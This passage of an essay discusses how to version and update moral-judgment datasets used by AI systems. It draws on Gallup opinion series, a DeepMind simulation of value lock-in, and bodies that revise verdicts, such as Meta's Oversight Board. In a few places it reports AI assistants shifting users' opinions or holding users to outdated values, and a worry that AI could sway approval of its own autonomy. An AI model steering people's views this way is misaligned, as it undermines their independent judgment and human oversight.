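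Restatements of the law work more like editions of a dataset. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes them to summarize the rules that US courts apply, and replaces them every few decades. The Second Restatement of Torts (civil wrongs) gave landowners different duties toward customers, social guests and trespassers. Under the Third, they owe reasonable care to nearly everyone except "flagrant" trespassers. Courts don't have to adopt a new edition, and some keep following the old one, so lawyers state which edition they mean.

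Some governments also let readers look up laws by date. The UK's official legislation website, for example, shows many acts as they stood on a chosen day. To do the same, a repository would need to record the date each new verdict starts to apply and the date the maintainers entered it. The entry date shows whether the verdict was available to a system when it gave an answer.

### How AI datasets handle versions

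AI developers already have some of these tools, but these mostly apply to whole datasets. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face keep a history of changes to a dataset's files, and users can request an earlier version. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions such as how its makers collected the data, who maintains it, and whether the maintainers will correct errors and keep supporting older versions. But a datasheet can't show which of 292,000 rules are out of date.

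Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove existing copies. MIT researchers withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after an audit found racist and misogynistic labels, and asked others to stop using it. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection drawn from the same images, remained one of the most widely used test sets in machine learning. Its continued use was reasonable because other researchers had relabeled its images under ten harmless categories, such as "frog" and "truck". But a notice about one dataset doesn't settle what should happen to datasets derived from it. This problem also applies to the Commonsense Norm Bank, since most of its judgments come from Social Chemistry 101.

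Maintainers publish a deprecation notice to tell users to stop relying on a dataset and to explain why. Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard form for these notices in 2022 that includes the reasons, a timeline and a way to appeal. A good notice should also name a replacement. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes image datasets, took down LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION released a cleaned version under a new name in August 2024, which made it easy to tell which version a developer had used.

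### A record for one moral case

The table shows how a repository could record one case and its revision. The case and all the numbers are invented. Current norm datasets lack most of these fields.

**Case:** A guest posts a group photo from a friend's party without asking the people in it.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | March 2021 | March 2026 |
| Population | US adults, 143 raters from one survey panel | Same panel and recruitment rules, 143 new raters |
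| Votes | 90 acceptable, 53 wrong | 61 acceptable, 82 wrong |
| Most common reason | Posting photos is a normal part of a party | Strangers can search for faces or make fakes from them |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Divided, leaning wrong |
| Status | Superseded | In force |
| Applies to events | From March 2021 | From March 2026 |
| Successor | Version 2 | None |
| Next review | March 2026 | March 2028 |

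When the review date arrives in March 2026, the maintainers mark version 1 as under review but leave it in use. They show the unchanged description to new raters, along with control cases for which they expect no change. Acceptance falls from 63% to 43% (z = 3.4, well above the 1.96 needed for significance), while ratings of the controls barely change. The maintainers conclude that opinion has shifted.

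It is less certain that most people now disapprove. The share of "wrong" votes is 57% (95% interval 49% to 65%), so the maintainers record the verdict as divided and schedule the next review for two years later. The reasons given suggest that the circumstances around the act changed more than people's values did. The maintainers might therefore add a second case in which the photo goes only to the other guests, so the new worry about strangers hardly applies.

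Next, they search for related cases that would still lead a system to the old verdict, such as one about posting a video from a wedding, and send those to raters as well. They publish version 2 with a notice and keep version 1 available for six months so that companies can test their products before switching. This serves the same purpose as letting existing surveillance orders run until they expire. The notice lists the models known to have been trained on version 1, because changing the record does not change those models.

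The record can't show when in those five years opinion changed, so a system judging a photo posted in 2024 should report both verdicts.

At $15 an hour and two minutes per rater, 143 ratings with short written reasons cost about $72, before survey company fees. Adding half an hour of a maintainer's time at $60 an hour brings the cost of a review to roughly $100. Reviewing every case in a 10,000-case repository once every four years would therefore cost about $250,000 a year. A single review of all 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101 would cost about $29 million, so its maintainers would have to test a few anchor cases on each subject and rerate the others only where opinion seemed to have changed.

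That budget leaves out the work of rerunning old models, which researchers who compare models on the repository would have to do whenever enough verdicts change. It also leaves out the risk to raters' privacy. Detailed records of raters' ages, incomes and locations make later waves easier to match, but they also make individual raters easier to identify. Maintainers could reduce this risk by publishing only group totals and restricting access to individual answers, but outside researchers would then find it harder to check whether a verdict had really changed.

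## How fast to update without following passing opinion

When new ratings differ from a stored verdict, maintainers must choose an update rate, the weight given to a new measurement relative to the stored value. A high rate makes the dataset follow every shift in opinion, including those that soon reverse, while a low rate keeps old verdicts in use long after most people have dropped them. Gallup's yearly surveys of American adults are a good test of both high and low rates, because acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose for two decades and then fell.

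### Gallup's yearly series

Every May since 2001, Gallup has phoned a random sample of adults and asked whether various behaviors are morally acceptable or morally wrong. The share calling gay or lesbian relations acceptable was 40% in 2001, first passed 50% in 2010, and reached 71% in 2022. It dropped to 64% in 2023, stayed there through 2025, and was 62% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

The table compares this with other behaviors, using yearly figures from Gallup (2023) and more recent ones from Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* and *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. Each number is the percentage of respondents who called the behavior "morally acceptable".

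| Behavior | First survey | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40 (2001) | 71 | 64 | 62 |
| Birth control | 89 (2012) | 92 | 90 | 83 |
| Divorce | 59 (2001) | 81 | 75 | 74 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 45 (2002) | 70 | 67 | 58 |
| Gambling | 63 (2003) | 71 | 63 | 57 |
| Sex between teenagers | 32 (2013) | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| The death penalty | 63 (2001) | 55 | 56 | 52 |
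| Abortion | 42 (2001) | 52 | 49 | 49 |

Acceptance of birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers, and cloning animals fell by six to nine points between 2025 and 2026. Most behaviors in the table are still more accepted than when Gallup first asked about them, but all are less accepted than in 2022.

### Reversal, partisanship or noise?

Part of the shift in acceptance could come from changes in Gallup's wording. Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, before settling on "gay or lesbian relations". The new wordings may have raised reported acceptance a little, but it did not jump when Gallup introduced them.

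The 2023 fall doesn't coincide with a change in method. Gallup (2022) and Gallup's 2023 report describe the same phone procedure, minimum share of cell phones and weighting variables. Gallup raised the cell phone minimum in 2024, and Gallup (2025) lists party identification as a new weighting variable. Pollsters use political weights because samples can lean to one side. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that its 2025 surveys would otherwise have had slightly too many Kamala Harris voters. The new weights probably didn't cause Gallup's lower 2026 figure, though. Combining each party's 2026 answers with the party mix of the 2024 sample, which Gallup had not weighted by party, also gives about 62%.

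Some of the fall is probably noise. Each 2026 Gallup figure is based on only about 750 people's answers, which gives a margin of error of 5 points. The margin for a difference between two such surveys is about 7 points, so the drop from 71% to 64% is borderline significant by itself. The 2023 sample also had somewhat more Republicans than the 2024 one. With the 2024 party mix, the 2023 figure would have been about 66%. The ten figures since 2017 average 65% and typically differ from that average by about 3 points, only slightly more than sampling error would produce if opinion had not changed.

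However, the fall in Republicans' acceptance of same-sex relations is hard to explain by chance. Gallup's *Fewer in U.S. Say Same-Sex Relations Morally Acceptable* reports that their acceptance fell from 56% to 41% in 2023. It was 40% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance fell by 8 points among independents between 2022 and 2026 and hardly changed among Democrats. If the parties kept their 2024 sizes, Republicans would account for nearly two-thirds of the national fall.

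Another possible explanation is that Americans have sorted themselves by party. In Gallup's *Values & Beliefs* (2019), 49% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats accepted gay or lesbian relations. By 2026 the figures were 35% and 81%, although the national figure was almost the same in both years. Part of the wider gap could come from people who accept these relations and no longer call themselves Republicans. Party labels do shift, though Good Authority's *The perfectly predictable pattern in partisanship* notes that newsworthy shifts often prove temporary. But if people changed only their party label, the national share would stay the same, so sorting can't explain a national fall of 9 points.

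Generational replacement can't explain the fall either. In 2026, 81% of adults under 35 accepted gay or lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those 55 and over, so replacement alone should have kept acceptance rising. The most likely explanation is that acceptance really did fall, but modestly and mostly among Republicans, and that chance had made the 2022 peak look somewhat higher than it was.

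The sharp falls in 2026 deserve more suspicion. Acceptance of birth control had stayed between 88% and 92% in every survey from 2012 to 2023, so it can serve almost as a control. It fell by 7 points in the same year that acceptance of gambling and cloning animals fell, which makes an unusual sample a plausible explanation. The changes within parties are also odd. Independents' acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points in a year while Republicans' rose by 12. Another survey would help a great deal in determining whether the falls are real.

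Frank Newport of Gallup, writing about the 2025 data, leaves open whether the downturn is temporary and advises watching it for longer. Maintainers who have to publish a verdict this year can't wait to find out, so they need a rule that works reasonably well either way.

### Updating by moving average

A simple rule is to move the stored value part of the way toward each new measurement:

new = (1 − r) × old + r × measured

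Here r is the update rate. If the stored value is 60% and a survey finds 70%, the new value is 65% when r is 0.5 and 61% when r is 0.1.

When opinion keeps moving in one direction, the stored value trails behind it. Let g be the gap just before an update. The update leaves a gap of (1 − r)g, and by the next year opinion has moved another v points, so the gap is (1 − r)g + v. It stops growing when

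g = (1 − r)g + v, which gives g = v / r

The stored value is then 1/r years behind just before each update. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose by about 1.5 points a year from 2001 to 2022. At that speed, the stored value is 3 points behind just before each update if r is 0.5, and 15 points behind if r is 0.1. Right after an update, the gaps are 1.5 and 13.5 points.

In exchange for the delay, a low rate smooths out sampling noise. If each survey has a random error of typical size σ, the error in the stored value settles at

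σ × √(r / (2 − r))

A rate of 0.5 therefore cuts the error to 58% of its original size, and a rate of 0.1 cuts it to 23%. Gallup's error of about 2.5 points would fall to 1.4 and 0.6 points. A low rate also limits the effect of a passing change in opinion. If acceptance dipped by 10 points for one year, the stored value would fall by 5 points at a rate of 0.5 and by 1 point at a rate of 0.1.

The table applies both rates to Gallup's series, starting from 40% in 2001.

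| Year | Measured | Stored, r = 0.5 | Stored, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52 | 49.9 | 43.9 |
| 2015 | 63 | 60.1 | 49.9 |
| 2016 | 60 | 60.0 | 50.9 |
| 2022 | 71 | 69.0 | 58.4 |
| 2023 | 64 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| 2026 | 62 | 63.3 | 60.1 |

The faster average passed 50% acceptance in 2011, a year after the surveys did, and the slower one passed it in 2016. In 2015, when only 34% of Americans called gay or lesbian relations wrong, the slower average still showed a narrow majority against acceptance.

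After 2022 the slower average kept rising while opinion fell, because it was still catching up with the earlier increase. By 2026 it was only 2 points too low, but that was luck, because opinion had fallen back toward it. If acceptance returns to 71%, the slower average will again be more than 10 points behind.

Maintainers could reduce the delay by adding the recent trend to the stored value, but this works badly when the trend reverses. Adding 1.5 points a year to the 2022 figure would have given 77% for 2026, 15 points more than Gallup measured.

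The best rate depends on how fast opinion moves. For a survey like Gallup's, the next table combines delay and noise into one typical error, measured in percentage points right after an update.

| Update rate | Opinion moves 1.5 points a year | Opinion moves 0.15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 (keep only the newest survey) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

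An update rate of about 0.2 suits a slow-moving norm but triples the error on a fast-moving one. Using 0.5 for every norm adds little error on slow ones and avoids the large errors on fast ones. Since the direction and speed of future change are uncertain, a rate that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low when each survey has 750 raters. With 50 raters, the noise would be several times greater and the best rate would be lower.

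The rate r applies to each update, so the interval between updates matters just as much. If maintainers review a case every four years, opinion moving at the speed of the Gallup series shifts 6 points between reviews, and even a rate of 0.5 leaves the stored value 12 points behind just before each review. After a gap that long, maintainers would often do better to discard the old value and collect enough new ratings to replace it.

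### When to change the label

Many datasets store a label such as "acceptable" instead of a percentage, so maintainers need a rule for when to change it. The simplest rule marks an act "acceptable" whenever more than 50% of survey respondents accept it and "wrong" otherwise. A waiting rule changes the label only after two surveys in a row fall on the other side of 50%. A supermajority rule changes it only when at least 60% of respondents disagree with the current label. The table shows the years in which each rule would have changed the label.

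| Behavior | 50% rule | Two surveys in a row | 60% for the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 2003, 2004, 2005 | 2006 | 2013 |
| Doctor-assisted suicide (to 2023) | 2004, 2005, 2008, 2010, 2014 | 2015 | Never |
| Medical testing on animals | 2023 | 2024 | Never |
| Abortion | 2022, 2025 | 2023, 2026 | Never |

The 50% rule follows real changes quickly but also reacts to noise. It would have changed the label for doctor-assisted suicide five times in eleven years, though acceptance stayed between 45% and 53%. It also handles undecided people badly. It would have marked abortion "wrong" in 2025, when 49% of Americans called it acceptable and 40% called it wrong.

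Waiting for a second survey removes four of the five label changes on doctor-assisted suicide and delays the change on gay and lesbian relations by one year. It protects less than it seems to when opinion stays close to 50%. Suppose true acceptance is steady at 49% and surveys have an error of 2.5 points. A single survey will show a majority for acceptance about a third of the time. Over ten years, the 50% rule is almost certain to change the label wrongly at least once, and the waiting rule still has about a 60% chance of doing so. A second survey also doesn't help when opinion really changes and then changes back after three years, as may have happened on abortion.

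The 60% rule makes almost no false changes, but it keeps labels that most people reject. The label "wrong" for gay and lesbian relations would have lasted five years longer than under the 50% rule. The same label for doctor-assisted suicide would have lasted at least until 2023, though no survey had ever found a majority who called the practice wrong.

The higher bar must apply both to changing a label to "acceptable" and to changing it back. If maintainers instead used "acceptable" only in years when at least two-thirds of respondents accepted an act, the label would change every time opinion crossed that cutoff, as it would under the 50% rule. The label for gay and lesbian relations would have changed in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023.

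Some of these errors come from using only two labels when the public is divided. Maintainers could use the label "divided", as in the party photo example, whenever neither view has 60%. Gay and lesbian relations would have been "divided" until 2014 and "acceptable" since. Abortion would have been "divided" for the whole period. This describes opinion much better, although noise can still change labels near the 60% thresholds. The label for having a baby outside marriage, for example, would have changed in 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2026. An AI system that gives advice can tell the user that people disagree, but one that has to decide whether to remove a forum post needs another rule for divided cases.

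Finding out whether a change is real requires the controls and matched samples of a proper drift test. The moving average and the waiting rule only determine how much damage a wrong reading does. Long reversals also happen, as when states brought back the death penalty after *Furman*, and waiting a year or two would not have revealed that in advance.

### The DeepMind model of value lock-in

So far the stored value has only followed opinion, but it may also influence opinion if people take advice from a system that relies on it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) present a Google DeepMind model of what could happen then. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems trained on people's past values keep people from changing those values.

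The simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in a space with 60 dimensions. Another point, E, stands for the values that best fit current social conditions, and it moves over time. The assistant keeps a model M of its user's values and updates it with a moving average, in which λ is the update rate:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

At each step, a person's values change through small random variation, a pull toward the average values of their social contacts, learning from society (a pull of strength w toward E), and the assistant's influence (a pull of strength α toward M). The researchers call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it is how strongly the assistant pulls people back toward their past values.

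Leaving out the social contacts and random variation, and letting E move at a constant speed v, the researchers work out how far everything falls behind. The assistant trails its user by v/λ, the same result as for a stored verdict. The user trails social conditions by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, twice the 20-step delay without the assistant. Raising the assistant's update rate to 0.5 cuts the delay to 24 steps. A slow update is therefore worse in this model than in the Gallup example, because the assistant's old value also slows change in the people it is supposed to follow.

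The researchers also tested sudden changes by moving E abruptly and counting the steps until people's average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with a more influential assistant, and much longer when a highly influential one (α above 0.25) also updated slowly (λ below 0.1). After an especially large shock, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly. Those with strongly influential ones fell into what the researchers call a trust trap, staying far from the new conditions but still using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them.

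Tomašev and colleagues' equations imply a long delay for the second group, although they describe its state as persistent. If E stays constant after the shock, M catches up with V and the assistant's pull disappears. At the default settings with α at 0.5, half of the remaining gap closes about every 90 steps, compared with every 14 steps for someone without an assistant. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, too soon to see a full recovery.

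The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence and update faster when users are far from current conditions. Reducing influence alone is not enough, because the assistant's outdated model pulls users back once its influence returns. The researchers warn that rapid adjustment could cause values to swing back and forth, and a real assistant could not directly observe E.

### Assumptions behind the conclusion

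The case for fast updating depends mainly on how the model defines well-being. People do better the closer their values are to E, so fitting current conditions counts as good by definition, and anything that slows adaptation counts as harm. The researchers prove that the total error always grows with α, but this follows largely from that definition. They acknowledge that if society moved toward abandoning human rights protections, attachment to older values might protect people, and that the model does not distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones.

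For the Gallup series, someone who thinks the rise in acceptance was moral progress would want fast updating before 2022 and slow updating afterward, while someone who thinks it was a mistake would want the reverse. Under the model, updating would be fast in both periods.

The model also assumes that the assistant reads its user's values without error. This removes the sampling noise that makes a rate of 1 worse than 0.65 in the table above, so the model leaves out the main practical reason to update slowly. It also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that the population never changes. The researchers say it applies only within a generation because it leaves out generational replacement.

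Unlike a personal assistant, a norm dataset gives everyone the same verdict. An extension of the model comes closer to this situation by adding values chosen by the developer, which draw all groups toward a common center even when people have little influence on one another. A shared repository could do the same to communities whose norms differ from the majority's, however often its maintainers updated it.

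### When AI advice changes the norms

There is some evidence that AI systems can change people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted users' opinions on policy issues. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments tested deliberate persuasion or slanted suggestions on political and factual questions, so they do not show that ordinary advice about weddings or manners would change a whole population's norms.

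Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term performative target shift for the general problem that an AI system's actions may change the values by which people later judge it. In Großmann's example, regular contact with AI systems could make people more willing to let them act independently. A survey would then show growing approval, which developers could cite as a reason to give the systems more freedom.

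Feedback could also freeze a norm without leaving any trace in the maintainers' measurements. Suppose advice based on the stored value pulls people's answers a fraction k of the way toward it. Each update then closes only r × (1 − k) of the true gap, meaning the gap between the stored value and what people would think without the advice. Just before an update,

true gap = v / (r × (1 − k))

measured gap = (1 − k) × true gap = v / r

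If v is 1.5, r is 0.5 and k is 0.2 (an invented figure), the true gap is 3.75 points, but the survey shows 3. If r is 0.1 instead, the true gap is 18.75 points and the survey shows 15. In both cases the survey shows the same gap as it would with no feedback, so maintainers can't discover k by surveying everyone more often.

An AI company could test whether a stored verdict influences users' views by randomly giving some users advice that mentions the verdict and others advice that leaves it out, then asking both groups for their own views some weeks later. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would be cheaper but less reliable, since the two groups differ in age, education and much else. Even the experiment would miss indirect influence, because users talk to people in the other group.

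Tomašev and colleagues also consider what happens if social conditions themselves respond to people's values, for example because institutions adapt to what people want. AI that holds people back then slows society too, which they call double stagnation. If outside forces would move conditions at speed u, and institutions follow people's values at rate κ, the actual speed of change is

u / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

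When κ equals w, conditions move at half of u even without AI. An assistant with α equal to λ reduces the speed to a third of u, and one with α five times λ reduces it to a seventh of u. No one has measured κ or α in a real society, so the formula shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

Feedback also makes the 50% rule riskier. If a survey shows 51% acceptance by chance, the label changes and the AI system starts telling people that the act is acceptable. Some of them may adopt that view, which could make the next survey seem to confirm the change. Telling people the percentage, or that opinion is divided, would probably put less pressure on them than a verdict does.

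### What slowness protects and whom it harms

The case for slow updating is strongest when measurements are poor or opinion is swinging. A slow rule prevents one unusual survey from changing what millions of people are told. It limits the damage from a wave of anger that follows a public event and fades within a year or two. It also gives groups that have recently won acceptance some protection against a backlash. Republicans' acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has fallen back to its level between 2005 and 2014. An AI system that followed Republican opinion closely would have returned to condemning such relations within a year of the peak in acceptance.

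Slow updating mainly harms the people whom the old verdict condemns. With a rate of 0.1, a system asked about a gay couple would have reported majority disapproval for six years after most Americans had stopped disapproving. The delay would have mattered far more to the couple than to the average user, and it would hardly have changed an accuracy score averaged over all users. The harm also grows with time. When 52% accept an act, either label misdescribes nearly half the public, so a delay does little extra harm. If the system still labels the act "wrong" once 63% accept it, it misinforms people about what most of their neighbors think.

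Better measurement favors faster updating, because it reduces the noise that slow updating guards against but not the harm to people whom a system still judges by an abandoned norm. For a system that reports what people think, an update rate of around 0.5 is therefore a reasonable default with yearly surveys of Gallup's size.

A system that acts on its verdicts might require stronger evidence to start condemning an act than to stop. It could stop as soon as a majority accepts the act, but start only when 60% call it wrong in two surveys in a row. Under this rule, the system would have stopped condemning gay and lesbian relations when acceptance rose in 2010, and would not have resumed when acceptance later fell. But the rule favors permissiveness, which is harder to defend when the act may harm someone else. Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from 65% in 2001 to 48% in 2023, and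 the system would still call it acceptable. People who think animals are the victims would reasonably object that the delay protects those doing the testing instead of the animals.

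## Who decides that a stored verdict is outdated

By 2023, fewer than half of Americans accepted medical testing on animals. An old verdict of "acceptable" is therefore outdated as a record of what people think, and anyone with a good survey can show this. But the survey is at most one piece of evidence that the verdict is outdated as guidance on how to treat animals, because the majority could have been right before and wrong now.

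### Record or guidance?

Delphi's makers say their system describes moral opinion, and Jiang and colleagues released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgments in it. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system like Delphi can't remain descriptive, because it tells the user how to behave when it answers "it's wrong" instead of reporting, as a survey would, that most people consider the act wrong. The critique first appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), which points out that three of Delphi's makers had marked some of its answers as approximately correct, including that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee.

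Talat and colleagues also object to treating an average of many opinions as ethics. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average came very close, but anyone could check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions can't be checked by measurement, and the average opinion may be a prejudice. In parts of Europe, for example, a majority holds hostile views of Roma people. Talat and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age can look absurd in the next. They say societies make such changes through argument, so people need a right to contest the current verdict. They use the term "populism without democracy" for a model that appeals to the majority but allows no debate.

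In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Moving from "most people believe this" to "everyone should do this" would take a further argument, which they don't make. They take no position on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, averaging many judgments might get closer to them, just as averaging people's guesses gets closer to the number of marbles in a jar. If not, the judgments can still be used to build a morality. They also don't think it matters that raters contradict one another. Philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and adjust both intuitions and principles until they fit, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

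The survey comparison works for an answer like "62% of US adults accepted this in 2026", but not for "it's wrong". The marble comparison works only if people's errors are independent and mostly cancel out. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

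Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds can share prejudices, which is why they checked Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They note that this standard excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. Both groups therefore think that guidance needs more than an average of opinions. They disagree about whether Delphi gives guidance, but users who enter a dilemma and read "it's wrong" will probably take it as advice.

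Researchers also often judge a model's moral guidance by how well it agrees with people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model that gives better advice than the public would lose points on such a test.

### Moral progress and moral decline

Many philosophers consider the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people to be moral progress, meaning that the new views are better and not just newer. If they are right, other changes can be moral decline, and the maintainers of a case repository meant as guidance should follow progress and resist decline. But the two can be hard to tell apart while they are happening.

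Indiana passed the first compulsory eugenic sterilization law in 1907, and many doctors, scientists and social reformers then considered such laws humane and modern. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). States sterilized more than 60,000 people. If maintainers had revised a repository of moral verdicts in 1927 to keep up with what they saw as moral progress, they might well have marked compulsory sterilization as acceptable.

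One way to judge a change is by how it came about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, writing about the abolition of slavery, argues that power biases people's moral views in their own favor, and that challenges from the people they mistreat can correct this bias. By this test, the shift toward eugenics was suspect from the start, because the people facing sterilization had almost no say in it. The test is less helpful on abortion, where both sides say they are defending someone vulnerable, or on animal testing, where the animals can't object.

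Another approach is to ask people which views are improvements. With funding from OpenAI, the nonprofit Meaning Alignment Institute tried this with 500 Americans. Participants described the values an AI system should draw on in difficult conversations, such as when advising someone considering an abortion. Other participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", in which a value ranks highly if people see many moves toward it as gains in wisdom.

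Ordinary ratings don't show whether people consider a change in opinion a gain in wisdom. If opinion shifts from A to B and most people, including former supporters of A, think the change made them wiser, dataset maintainers have some reason to treat it as more than fashion. However, converts to a bad ideology usually think they have become wiser too, and in 1927 many people would have said this about accepting eugenics.

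No test reliably identifies moral progress, so much depends on who decides that a verdict is outdated. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) write that a concrete value that works today can become outdated. They also describe combining different people's values as a question of social choice as well as optimization, and ask who should make the decisions.

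### Candidates for the job

Dataset owners usually decide by default. When Delphi's first users publicized its racist and pro-genocide answers, its owners added a disclaimer within days and soon required users to accept terms and conditions, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The owners could act quickly because they needed nobody's permission. But outsiders had no way to force a change, so an outdated verdict that never embarrassed the owners might have stayed forever.

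New raters corrected Delphi's answers for the improved model, Delphi+. But Delphi's owners chose which questions the raters saw, and the raters saw Delphi's answer before giving their own. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, so this method probably finds too few outdated verdicts. When raters disagreed, Jiang and colleagues kept the different answers in the training data instead of choosing one.

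**Experts** corrected a verdict they had defended for decades when the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1973 to remove homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. Gay activists had disrupted the association's meetings for several years, and a committee of the association heard from both activists and researchers. Opponents forced a vote of the whole membership, and 58% of those who voted upheld the decision.

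The people affected are often the first to notice that a verdict is outdated. In 2020 Kennedy Mitchum, a recent college graduate, wrote to Merriam-Webster that its dictionary's definition of racism left out systemic racism, and that people cited it to dismiss her experiences. The editors agreed to revise the entry but kept the final decision. That makes sense for a dictionary, because one person's complaint is a good reason to check how people use a word but can't show how most people use it.

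**A representative assembly** can weigh evidence that most survey respondents never hear. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected Irish citizens spent five weekends on the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the ban, and 64% of those voting favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Voters repealed the ban in 2018 with 66% in favor. But in 2024 voters rejected by large margins two amendments, on the family and on women's role in the home, that the government had drafted after another assembly. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the result doesn't clearly show whether voters disagreed with the assembly itself.

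Regulators already maintain large collections of verdicts. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) decides which films are suitable for children of different ages, and consults the public every four or five years. About 12,000 people took part before it issued its 2024 guidelines. Respondents were more relaxed than before about cannabis in films for young teenagers, and more worried about sex scenes. That year the BBFC also raised *Mary Poppins* (1964) from U, suitable for all, to PG, because a character uses a derogatory old term for a people of southern Africa. It reviewed the rating because the distributor had resubmitted the film, and films that nobody resubmits keep their old ratings.

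**Courts** usually consider decisions about individual people rather than whole datasets. Talat and colleagues note that EU data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions. Someone who lost a job because of an outdated verdict might use that right, but a user who only received outdated advice probably could not.

**The AI system itself** could review verdicts cheaply and constantly. Anthropic, for example, asked earlier versions of its model Claude for feedback on the document that sets out Claude's values. Talat and colleagues objected in 2022 that language models imitate text without understanding it, but this is much less convincing about today's models. Their other objection is still strong: nobody can hold a model responsible, and the people whose past judgments it learned from have no control over its new ones. A model may also just repeat the old opinions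 in its training data.

| Who decides | Who can start a review | Main evidence | Who can appeal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset owners | The owners | Whatever they choose | Nobody outside | Correcting only what embarrasses them |
| Fresh raters | The owners | The raters' own opinions | Nobody, unless the owners ask again | Shared prejudice |
| Experts | Their profession, often under pressure | Research and testimony | Members of the profession | Protecting an established view |
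| People affected | Anyone who complains | Experience of harm | Other members of the group, if anyone asks them | Unrepresentative complainants |
| Assembly | Usually a government | Experts and personal testimony | Voters, if there is a referendum | Organizers steering the agenda |
| Regulator such as the BBFC | The distributor | The film and public consultation | The distributor | Ignoring old cases |
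| Court | Someone with a legal claim | The facts of one dispute | Either side | Slow and expensive |
| AI system | The developer | Training data and supplied documents | Users, by complaining to the developer | Repeating old opinions |

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the closest thing to a court for stored verdicts on online conduct. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is a group of outside experts who review decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Users can appeal to the board after Meta rejects their appeal, and Meta can also refer cases. A panel considers evidence from the company, the user, experts and the public, and a majority of the whole board must approve the panel's decision. Meta must carry out the decision on the post unless that would break the law. It must also respond to the board's advice about changing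 the underlying policy, but it can reject that advice.

Under the board's charter, past decisions have value as precedents and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. They are weaker than binding precedents, and the charter has no separate test for abandoning one. The board also issues short summary decisions, mostly on cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake, and these don't count as precedents. A case repository could usefully make the same distinction, so that routine corrections fix individual entries without guiding new cases.

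Two cases about nudity show how the board builds on its earlier work. In January 2021 it ruled that Meta should not have removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, because Meta's own rules allowed nudity for that purpose. In January 2023 it ruled in favor of a transgender and nonbinary couple who had posted bare-chested photos, and asked Meta to rewrite its nudity policy. The board didn't need to overrule the first decision, because the breast cancer post could fit an exception to the policy even if the policy was badly drafted.

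Meta has also asked the board whether a rule was out of date. In July 2022 it requested advice on whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. In April 2023 the board said Meta should keep the rule while the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted, but should start to reassess each of the roughly 80 claims it was removing. The emergency ended that May, and in June Meta dropped the rule in countries without an emergency of their own. The review worked partly because the rule depended on an event that an outside organization would announce, and few everyday norms have such a clear end point.

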